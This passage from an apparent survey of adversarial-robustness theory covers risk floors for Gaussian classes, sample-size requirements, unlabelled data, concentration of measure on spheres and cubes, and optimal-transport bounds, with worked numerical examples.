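Let $z^*$ be the best shift. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the optimal weights as $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$, which are also the best weights for the shifted clouds with no further attack. Because $z^*$ is the allowed point closest to $\mu$, no allowed shift goes further in the direction of $w$. Shifting by $z^*$ is therefore the worst attack on this classifier, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=w\cdot z^*$. The numerator becomes $w\cdot(\mu-z^*)=\alpha^{*2}$ and the denominator is $\alpha^*$, so the adversarial risk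 is exactly $Q(\alpha^*)$.

If the budget is large enough to include μ, the attacker can move both means to the origin. The two classes then look identical, the floor is 50%, and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer.

### A worked example

If 1,000 independent features each have variance 1, with mean 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, a classifier that uses a single feature errs 46% of the time. The length of μ is $0.1\sqrt{1000}\approx3.16$, so using all the features lowers the clean error to $Q(3.16)$, or 0.08%.

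An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 can change each feature by at most a twentieth of its standard deviation, but this halves every mean, so α* falls to 1.58 and the floor rises to 5.7%. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can cancel the means, and the floor is 50%. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 barely raises the floor, to 0.09%, and the attacker needs a budget of 3.16 to raise it to 50%.

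The clean error rate does not determine the floor. Dan and colleagues compare two means of length 6, one spread evenly over all $d$ features and the other concentrated in a single feature. Both give a clean error of about one in a billion. With 1,000 features and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $6/\sqrt d \approx 0.19$, the floor is 50% for the spread-out mean but only about three in a billion for the concentrated one.

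### When clean accuracy and robustness conflict

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget and independent features of variance 1, the best shift moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the mean is within ε of it. The optimal weight of each feature is its shifted mean. As the budget grows, the optimal classifier drops the weak features one after another, even though they are useful when there is no attack.

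Suppose one feature has mean 2 and another 1,000 have mean 0.1. The formula for $R_\varepsilon(w)$ gives these error rates for the classifiers that are optimal at three different budgets:

| Classifier optimal for | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.009% | 0.87% | 15.5% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.60% | 7.0% |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The classifier in the last row, which uses only the strong feature, has about 250 times the clean error of the classifier in the first row but less than a fifth of its adversarial risk at ε = 0.1. No classifier has the lowest value in every column, so a designer has to decide which budget to prepare for.

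The conflict doesn't always arise. In the earlier example with 1,000 equal means, equal weights are optimal for every budget below 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same classifier is optimal for every budget when the attacker's norm matches the shape of the clouds, as with an $\ell_2$ budget and round clouds. They attribute the conflict to a mismatch between the two, which lets the attacker erase weak features with a small budget.

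More data doesn't resolve the conflict if the learning method converges to the wrong classifier. One simple method uses the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training examples as its weights. With enough data this average approaches μ, which is optimal for round clouds without an attack. Dan and colleagues simulated this method with 50 features, ε = 0.1 and up to 12,800 examples, on distributions where only one feature's mean exceeded ε. The method's adversarial risk levelled off above the floor. When that feature has mean 1.1 and the others have mean 0.1, the formula gives a limiting risk of 19.9%, compared with a floor of 15.9%. Dan and colleagues' own method estimates μ and Σ and solves the minimisation with these estimates, and its risk converges to the floor.

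### How many examples learning takes

Even when the floor is close to zero, a learner may need many examples to get near it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study spherical Gaussian classes. The vector μ has length $\sqrt d$, so the feature means have a typical size of 1, and each feature has standard deviation σ of order $d^{1/4}$. They choose this noise level so that one labelled example is enough for low clean risk. With high probability, using $yx$ from that example as the weights gives a clean error of at most 1%.

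Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ of at most ¼, a classifier built from the average of about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples has an adversarial risk of at most 1%. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an average adversarial risk of at least $\frac12(1-1/d)$, which is practically no better than guessing. Both sample sizes are stated up to constant factors. For budgets below $\frac14d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough to keep the risk at or below 1%.

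The reason is that noise in the weights strengthens the attack but barely changes the clean margin. With $n$ examples, each weight equals the true mean plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Over many features the noise largely cancels in the product $w\cdot\mu$, which stays close to $d$. It doesn't cancel in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up absolute values and is about $0.8\,d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ when the noise dominates. The attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times this norm, which exceeds the average margin when $n$ is below about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

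The lower bound uses the mean-shifting attack again. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each feature mean comes from a standard normal distribution and that the learner knows this. After seeing the sample, the learner's best estimate of μ is the sample average shrunk toward zero. If no entry of this estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can shift both classes by the estimate, which leaves every learning algorithm without information that separates them. The factor $\log d$ appears because ε must be at least as large as the largest of the $d$ entries, which is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times the typical one.

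Bhagoji and colleagues close the gap between the two bounds by computing the risk of the best possible learning rule under the same assumption. It is the Gaussian floor with the learner's estimate in place of μ, averaged over training samples. For a million features, σ = 20 and ε = 0.25, these formulas give:

| Examples | Sample average, clean | Sample average, attacked | Best possible rule, attacked |
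|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 98% | 7% |
| 15 | below 0.001% | 68% | 0.5% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | 1.6% | below 0.001% |

The risk floor when μ is known is practically zero here, so all the adversarial risk in the table comes from having too few examples. The best rule needs noticeably fewer examples than the sample average because it removes weights too small to survive the attack. The original lower bound is rather loose at this size. Before simplification, it is 29% for one example and practically zero for ten.

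The result depends on the chosen noise level, the target error and the prior. It is an average over randomly drawn means, so it proves that some means are hard, but not that all are. Dan and colleagues drop the prior and consider the worst case among all Gaussian pairs with the same α*. They find that the lowest achievable excess over the floor is of order $e^{-\alpha^{*2}/2}\,d/n$, up to lower-order factors in α*. The clean rate has the same form, with $\|\mu\|_\Sigma$ in place of α*.

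Approaching the optimal risk for each setting, with or without an attack, therefore takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, and the extra examples needed for robustness come from the exponential factor. In the example with 1,000 equal means, a budget of 0.05 reduces the squared distance from 10 to 2.5, which makes this factor about 43 times larger. The $\sqrt d$ separation applies instead to the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error, such as 1%, when the noise is low enough that one example suffices without an attack.

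It also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues construct a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1 and leans slightly towards the correct class. One example again gives low clean risk, and linear classifiers again need many more under attack. But rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes any $\ell_\infty$ attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, they found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

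### Unlabelled data

Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for self-training, which fits a first classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and fits a second classifier to those guesses. They set the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a clean error of at most a third. With labelled examples only, $4n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ are enough for an adversarial risk of 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same risk with $n_0$ labelled examples and $288n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled ones. The total is larger by a constant factor, but the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension.

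The first classifier doesn't need to be robust to attack, because it only labels clean inputs. If most of its guesses are right, the wrong ones shorten the average of the relabelled inputs without turning it far from the direction of μ. Averaging more inputs reduces the noise, which reduces the excess $\ell_1$ norm that the attacker exploits. In the million-feature example, a classifier trained on one labelled input guesses about 99.4% of the labels correctly. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for the original Gaussian model, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled point suffices if there are enough unlabelled ones.

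The unlabelled inputs have to come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues also consider a mixture in which only a fraction $q$ of the unlabelled inputs carry signal and the rest are noise. Self-training then needs $1/q$ times as many relevant inputs, and so $1/q^2$ times as many inputs in total. If one input in ten is relevant, it needs 100 times as many in total.

In 2019 experiments with deep networks, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 62.5% against the strongest attack they tried, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. TRADES, then a leading training method, reached 55.4% using only the labelled images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point, which supports the prediction that the inputs matter more than the labels.

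The Gaussian model still motivates new training methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue for training networks to give consistent answers on different versions of an image, citing the result that about $\sqrt d$ unlabelled points close the gap. But they follow the usual convention for comparing such methods and use altered copies of the training images instead of new data. The theorem does not cover these copies because they are not independent draws from the distribution.

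### Beyond Gaussian classes

Gaussian clouds of equal shape have a flat optimal boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow the boundary to curve and oscillate. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label +1. The best clean classifier answers +1 where η is at least ½. They measure adversarial risk as an excess over the clean risk of that classifier, and show that for every classifier $f$ and every distribution this excess lies between

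$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal E_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal E_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f).$$

Here $\mathcal E_0(f)$ is the excess clean risk, and $B_\varepsilon(f)$ is the prediction-change risk, the probability that an attack can change $f$'s prediction. $B_\varepsilon(f)$ depends on the size of the classifier's decision boundary and how many inputs lie near it.

Their rates apply to inputs in the unit cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and to attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget. Two further properties of the distribution matter:

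- The smoothness $s_j$ of η in each feature. For $s_j\le1$, changing feature $j$ by $t$ changes η by at most a constant times $t^{s_j}$, and larger values of $s_j$ limit its derivatives.
- The margin exponent $a$. The probability that η is within $t$ of ½ is at most a constant times $t^a$, so a larger $a$ means fewer ambiguous inputs.

Let $\bar s$ be the harmonic mean of the smoothness values and $s$ the smallest of them. For the hardest distribution in this family, the lowest possible excess is of order

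$$n^{-\bar s(1+a)/(2\bar s+d)}+\psi(\varepsilon),\qquad \psi(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^{\,s(1+a)/(s+1)}\ \text{ if } as<1 .$$

If $as>1$, ψ(ε) is simply ε. At $as=1$ it is also ε, except that for $s>1$ it includes an extra factor of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The fractional power comes from small oscillations of η around ½. In an oscillation of width $h$, η departs from ½ by about $h^s$, so ignoring it increases a classifier's clean risk by about $h^{s+1}$. If the classifier follows the oscillation instead, the attacker can push nearby inputs across the extra piece of boundary, which adds about ε to the adversarial risk. The two increases are equal at $h=\varepsilon^{1/(s+1)}$. The margin condition allows about $h^{as-1}$ such oscillations, and multiplying by ε gives ψ(ε). For $s=1$ and $a=\tfrac12$, ψ(ε) is $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, a budget of 0.01 then adds about 3.2 percentage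 points of risk, compared with 1 point when the increase is linear.

More data reduces only the first term. The second remains even when the learner knows the distribution, so up to constants it is the largest gap between the adversarial risk floor and the lowest clean risk in this family. The gap depends only on the least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in the other features speeds up learning but doesn't change the gap's order. Two Gaussian classes don't satisfy the density assumption, but their floor also rises linearly for small budgets.

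Simulation results are consistent with this division. Zhang and colleagues generated data with one rough feature and one smooth feature, and fitted local polynomials in small cells. Using cells with different widths in the two directions lowered adversarial risk noticeably for small attacks, but made little difference for large ones, where the second term dominates. They also tested the method on 569 breast tumour records, using three features rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over 17 attack budgets from 0 to 0.08, its test error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network. This suggests the method works on a small problem, but one data set cannot confirm the exponents.

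The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness appears here again as a difference in rates. With one feature, $s=1$, $a=\tfrac12$ and a budget of $n^{-1/2}$, the best adversarial excess is of order $n^{-3/8}$. If the classifier must also learn at the best clean rate, the best order is $n^{-1/3}$. This is larger by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which grows without limit but, ignoring constants, is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

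## High-dimensional spheres and cubes: vulnerability from concentration of measure

The minimum risk for two Gaussian classes rises because an attacker can make inputs of opposite classes look alike. On some high-dimensional distributions, classifiers are vulnerable even when the classes are far apart and a perfect classifier exists. The argument assumes only that the classifier makes a few mistakes on unaltered inputs.

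It rests on concentration of measure. In certain high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a non-negligible share of the probability, including a classifier's errors. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs, $E$ the error region (the inputs on which the classifier is wrong), and $E_\varepsilon$ the set of points within ε of $E$. The clean risk is $P(E)$ and the error-region risk is $P(E_\varepsilon)$. Define

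$$m(r,\varepsilon)=\inf\{P(E_\varepsilon):\ P(E)\ge r\}.$$

Every classifier with a clean risk of at least $r$ then has an error-region risk of at least $m(r,\varepsilon)$. This lower bound applies only to imperfect classifiers, since a classifier with no errors has an error-region risk of zero at every budget.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that must tell which of two spheres a random point lies on. The spheres are in $n$ dimensions and centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Checking whether the point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no alteration shorter than 0.15 can make this rule misclassify a point.

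Suppose another classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved this in 1977. It is an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size grow least when all points within a fixed distance are added to them.

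The remaining step is to find where a cap of 1% begins. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates sum to 1, so a coordinate typically has size $1/\sqrt n$, and for large $n$ its distribution is nearly Gaussian. In 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.0447. Only 1% of a Gaussian lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins just 0.104 above the equator. Most other points are near the equator too, and their average distance from the cap is also about 0.104. With $Q$ again the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies, approximately,

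$$d(E)\ \le\ \frac{Q^{-1}(P(E))}{\sqrt n}.$$

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so 0.104 is a short distance. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.104 can fool the classifier on at least half of the inner sphere, and one who can move them by up to 0.208 can fool it on at least 99%. Even doubling the average distance requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

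### What the trained networks did

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. The nearest errors they found on the inner sphere were 0.18 away on average. A cap holding one ten-millionth of the sphere would be about 0.23 away, so the network's errors are somewhat closer than they have to be. The same search found no errors when the spheres were in fewer than 100 dimensions.

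They also trained 60 models, using three architectures with up to 29 million parameters and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, so the networks were about as robust on this problem as their clean errors allowed.

One of the architectures shows where such rare errors come from. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i\alpha_iz_i^2=1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. All of them did when the network was trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, well over half fell outside the range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes,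 so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the length onto axes with coefficients outside the range.

Training can even create these errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network starting from a perfect solution, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

The networks' vulnerability was not inevitable, since one of them reached a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that spectral features, which depend on the distances among the data points, also give a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest sample. Nearest-neighbour classification fails because a point on the outer sphere typically lies 1.84 from other points on its own sphere but only 1.64 from points on the inner one.

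### The general theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that the argument extends beyond the sphere. Let $\kappa(\varepsilon)=1-m(\tfrac12,\varepsilon)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $\varepsilon$ from a set containing half the probability. If a classifier's clean risk exceeds $\kappa(\varepsilon_1)$, its error-region risk is more than 50% at budget $\varepsilon_1$ and at least $1-\kappa(\varepsilon_2)$ at budget $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

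Suppose that the inputs within $\varepsilon_1$ of an error had at most half the probability. The other inputs would have at least half, so by the definition of κ, all but at most $\kappa(\varepsilon_1)$ of the probability would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of them. The error region has probability greater than $\kappa(\varepsilon_1)$, so some error would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of one of these other inputs, even though they are all further than $\varepsilon_1$ from every error. This contradiction proves the first claim, that the inputs within $\varepsilon_1$ of an error have more than half the probability. By the definition of κ again, widening that set by $\varepsilon_2$ leaves out at most $\kappa(\varepsilon_2)$ of the probability.

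The theorem has force when κ falls quickly. In a normal Lévy family, $\kappa(\varepsilon)\le k_1e^{-k_2n\varepsilon^2}$ for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, and an attacker can raise a clean risk of $r$ to $1-\gamma$ with any budget above

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/r)}+\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\,n}} .$$

For the unit sphere, $k_1$ is about 0.63 and $k_2$ about ½. With 500 dimensions and a clean risk of 1%, the theorem gives a budget of 0.13 for an adversarial risk of 50% and 0.26 for 99%. Calculating from the exact shape of the cap gives 0.104 and 0.208.

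This looser bound covers many more distributions, including any with independent features when the budget counts altered features. With 10,000 features and a clean risk of 1%, altering about 230 features is enough to raise the risk to 50%, whatever the distribution of each feature. The sharper result of Diochnos and colleagues for uniformly random bits gave 117. Independence is a strong condition, however, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

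Groups of rotations are also normal Lévy families. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that untrained convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, at any constant depth and any width.

### Smooth generators

Other bounds hold even if the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs. They replace the error region with the region that the classifier assigns to the other classes, and an extra assumption about the data ensures that this region is close to most inputs.

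Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator $g$ turns $d$ independent standard normal variables, called latent variables, into an image. The generator must be smooth, for instance with Lipschitz constant $L$. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, then the prediction-change risk satisfies

$$B_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2L^2)} .$$

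At $\varepsilon=2L$ this is 83%. The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent variables: among sets of equal Gaussian measure, half-spaces grow least when expanded by a fixed distance. By smoothness, a short move in the latent variables changes the image only slightly.

Whether $2L$ is small depends on the number of latent variables, $d$, and not directly on the number of pixels. If $L=1$ and images have the same typical length as the latent vectors, about $\sqrt d$, an alteration of length 2 is 20% of an image's length when $d=100$ and 2% when $d=10{,}000$.

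Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with networks of the time, using generators with 100 latent variables. For CIFAR-10, the theory implies that an alteration of at most 10% of the typical image length changes the prediction on a quarter of the images. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough, or 0.8% when the altered image also had to come from the generator. For SVHN, the bound was 36%, and 1.4% was enough for the most robust network. Part of the gap arises because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative. For alterations to the latent variables, where smoothness plays no role, the bound was between 2.4 and 6.4 times the measured values.

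The theorem holds for any classifier, so it also covers human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are hard to fool with small alterations, as most work on adversarial examples assumes, then a smooth generator with very many latent variables cannot be an accurate model of natural images. A generator that jumps between classes avoids the bound at small perturbation budgets, because no small change takes an image from one class to another.

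### Bounded densities on the cube

An image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in the unit cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that each class has a bounded density there. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density of that class, where a uniform distribution has density 1. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the corrupted-instance risk on inputs from this class is at least

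$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The other classes occupy at least half of the cube, so only a tiny volume is more than ε away from them. A class with bounded density can have only a little of its probability in that volume.

For a class spread uniformly over the cube, the bound at ε = 1 is 99.97%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is about 0.018 per value. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) explains that the change per pixel can become arbitrarily small as the dimension grows, provided $U$ stays bounded.

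This condition is hard to believe for real images, whose classes occupy far smaller regions than a cube with half the side length. Even for a class that fills such a cube, $U$ is $2^{3072}$. The bound is then vacuous until ε reaches about 18.4, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of its full range.

The choice of norm also matters. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the theorem gives the same formula, which is vacuous at 8/255 even for $U=1$. A better proof would not help much, because for a classifier that only thresholds the first pixel at ½, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can change the output on only 6% of the cube.

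Shafahi and colleagues also show that more pixels do not by themselves make a problem harder. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies each image's $\ell_2$ norm by $b$. The lowest risk any classifier can reach on the enlarged images at budget $b\varepsilon$ then equals the lowest risk on the originals at budget $\varepsilon$. The dimension grows by a factor of $b^2$, but $U$ grows enough to cancel the effect. In their experiments, ordinary training gave less robust classifiers on the enlarged images. With adversarial training, the budget a classifier could withstand doubled each time the side length doubled, which matches the theorem's scaling for the best possible classifier.

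Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. They found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, and attribute this partly to a lower $U$, since CIFAR-10 images vary more. Dimension doesn't explain the difference, because it is nearly equal for the two datasets. But the comparison tested particular classifiers, so it can't establish how much of the difference comes from the data.

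### Measuring concentration in image data

Researchers can test the argument by looking for a set that contains, say, 1% of real images and has few others nearby. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues used a half-space containing the 1% of test images furthest out in the direction of greatest variance. The average $\ell_2$ distance to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a clean risk of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. MNIST differs from a sphere because most of its variance lies in about 100 directions, and a set of errors at the extreme of a high-variance direction is far from most images.

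Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method for estimating $m(r,\varepsilon)$. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, they group the images in the densest parts of the data into clusters, cover each cluster with a box, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They adjust the boxes until that region holds a fraction $r$ of the training images, then count the test images within $\varepsilon$ of it. For $\ell_2$ budgets, they build the error region from balls. Simple shapes are necessary because a flexible region, such as one defined by a neural network, can fit the training images but not new ones.

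The table compares the regions they found with trained networks from 2018 and 2019. Each cell gives the clean risk first, then the risk under attack.

| Data and budget | Best error region found | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

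On MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the network's risk seems close to the floor, but in the other two rows the risk is far above it. The CIFAR-10 network is no longer a good benchmark, since Carmon and colleagues trained a network in 2019 with extra unlabelled images and measured a risk of 37.5% at the same budget.

The estimates are themselves too high, because a search over boxes can miss a better region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched over half-spaces instead. Their reason comes from Gaussian data. If $s$ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance, then for an $\ell_2$ budget

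$$P(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ Q\big(Q^{-1}(P(E))-\varepsilon/s\big),$$

and a half-space facing in that direction attains equality. Correlated pixels make $s$ large, and a large $s$ makes the data less concentrated.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using half-spaces reduced the estimated floor from about 18%, the 2019 estimate, to less than 7%. The clean risk is about 5%, so an attack on the best region adds only about two percentage points. For example, a classifier might err only on the darkest 5% of images. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can lower an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so the attack works only on images already close to the threshold.

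No realistic classifier errs in that pattern, which is a weakness of the estimates. They ignore labels, so they allow error regions full of images that any sensible classifier gets right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the images leading models get wrong tend to have less certain labels than randomly chosen images. It therefore considers only error regions whose average label uncertainty is above a threshold. This restriction cannot lower the minimum, so the minimum for realistic classifiers may be higher than 7%.

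### Localised data

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) takes the opposite approach and derives what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. For inputs in the unit ball, away from its edge, and an $\ell_2$ budget, it proves that a classifier can have an adversarial risk of at most δ only if at least one class is "concentrated", meaning that all but a share δ of the class's probability lies in a set of very small volume. This is nearly the reverse of what the word means in concentration of measure.

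If the average risk is at most δ, some class has a risk of at most δ. Let $S$ be the set of points that the classifier safely assigns to that class. Every ball of radius ε around a point of $S$ must fit inside the unit ball. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of sums of sets, then limits $S$ to a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of the unit ball's volume. For n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this fraction is less than $10^{-133}$.

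Localisation is sufficient for robustness if the classes' regions are also far enough apart. Without this condition, two classes could occupy the same small region. Suppose each class has all but δ of its probability in its own region, and any two regions are more than 2ε apart. Then a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest region has an adversarial risk of at most δ, because altering an input in its own class's region by at most ε leaves it closer to that region than to any other.

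The concentric spheres satisfy these conditions. They have zero volume and are 0.3 apart, so localisation guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists for every budget below 0.15. But because of concentration of measure, any classifier that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong is vulnerable on half of that sphere at a budget of 0.104.

At a given clean risk, there appears to be more room to improve robustness on real images than on spheres. On the spheres, the trained networks' errors were already about as far away as possible, so only a lower clean risk could have made the networks more robust. On images, the position of the errors matters much more than their number. Gilmer and colleagues cite an adversarially trained MNIST network whose average distance to an error was about 5.0, nearly four times that of their ordinary network, even though the adversarially trained network had twice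 the clean risk. The 5.0 comes from an attack and may be too large, but the adversarially trained network's errors were clearly farther away on average.

A low clean risk is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an image classifier to be fairly robust, and high dimension is not a reason to expect every defence to fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere argument alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. It suggests that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with available algorithms. The measurements on images leave that possibility open, because researchers found error regions that would be hard to attack but did not produce a classifier with such regions.

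## Image data sets: the adversarial risk that class overlap forces

Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a horse are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same third image within the budget. A classifier gives that image only one label, so the attacker can make it err on at least one of the two photographs. If many images of opposite classes can be paired in this way, no classifier can have a low adversarial risk. Unlike the argument from concentration of measure, this one applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes without an attack.

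### The optimal-transport theorem

Bhagoji and colleagues turned this idea into an exact formula for the adversarial risk floor. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of their inputs. A coupling is a rule for drawing pairs $(X_+,X_-)$ in which $X_+$ has distribution $P_+$ and $X_-$ has distribution $P_-$, while the two may depend on each other in any way. If the budget is in a norm, an attacker can alter two inputs into the same input exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both. The theorem is

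$$\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\tfrac12\,\max_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\big[\|X_+-X_-\|\le2\varepsilon\big].$$

Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen quantity, here the fraction of probability mass that moves farther than 2ε. If the minimum fraction is $C$, adversarial risk is at least $(1-C)/2$.

The lower bound holds because, under any coupling of the two classes, an adversary can make a classifier err on at least one member of every pair that is at most 2ε apart. The error rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least the probability of such a pair, and the adversarial risk is half their sum. The proof that a classifier can reach this bound uses Kantorovich duality, which turns the search for the best coupling into a search for two functions, one per class. Bhagoji and colleagues show that functions with only the values 0 and 1 are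 enough. These functions mark the inputs on which the best classifier errs under attack, and that classifier can be constructed from them.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of a similar result. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020), the lower bound also covers attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. Dohmatob rewrites the transport cost without couplings, which for a norm budget gives

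$$C=\sup_U\big[P_+(U)-P_-(U_{2\varepsilon})\big],$$

where $U_{2\varepsilon}$ is the set of points within 2ε of $U$. The floor is low only if some region holds most of one class and has almost none of the other class within 2ε of it.

Dohmatob also derives explicit bounds from how tightly each class clusters. The crudest pairs inputs at random. If each class has 99% of its probability within distance $r$ of its centre, and the centres are $m$ apart, then at least 98% of random pairs are at most $m+2r$ apart. The floor is therefore at least 49% at a budget of $r+m/2$. For the two Gaussian classes with 1,000 equal means, that budget is about 36 in $\ell_2$, although the exact floor is already 50% at 3.16. The budgets differ this much because random pairs are much further apart than the pairs in a good coupling.

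The best coupling also describes an attack, which moves both members of each close pair to their midpoint. Because this attack doesn't depend on the classifier, Dohmatob suggests altering the inputs in advance and training on them in the ordinary way, instead of using adversarial training. That advice is doubtful for a suboptimal classifier, because a different attack may do it more damage.

### From couplings to matchings

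On a sample with $n$ examples per class, finding the best coupling is a matching problem. Two examples of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. If the largest matching has $M$ pairs, the floor on adversarial risk for the sample is $M/(2n)$.

Suppose each input is a single number and ε is 5. The negative class has examples at 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60, and the positive class has examples at 52, 65, 80, 90 and 100. Three pairs conflict: 45 with 52, 60 with 52, and 60 with 65. The largest matching has two pairs, 45 with 52 and 60 with 65, so every classifier errs under attack on at least two of the ten examples. A classifier that answers "positive" above 55 achieves this minimum of 2/10. It errs on 52 and 60, but the attacker cannot push any of the other eight examples across the threshold.

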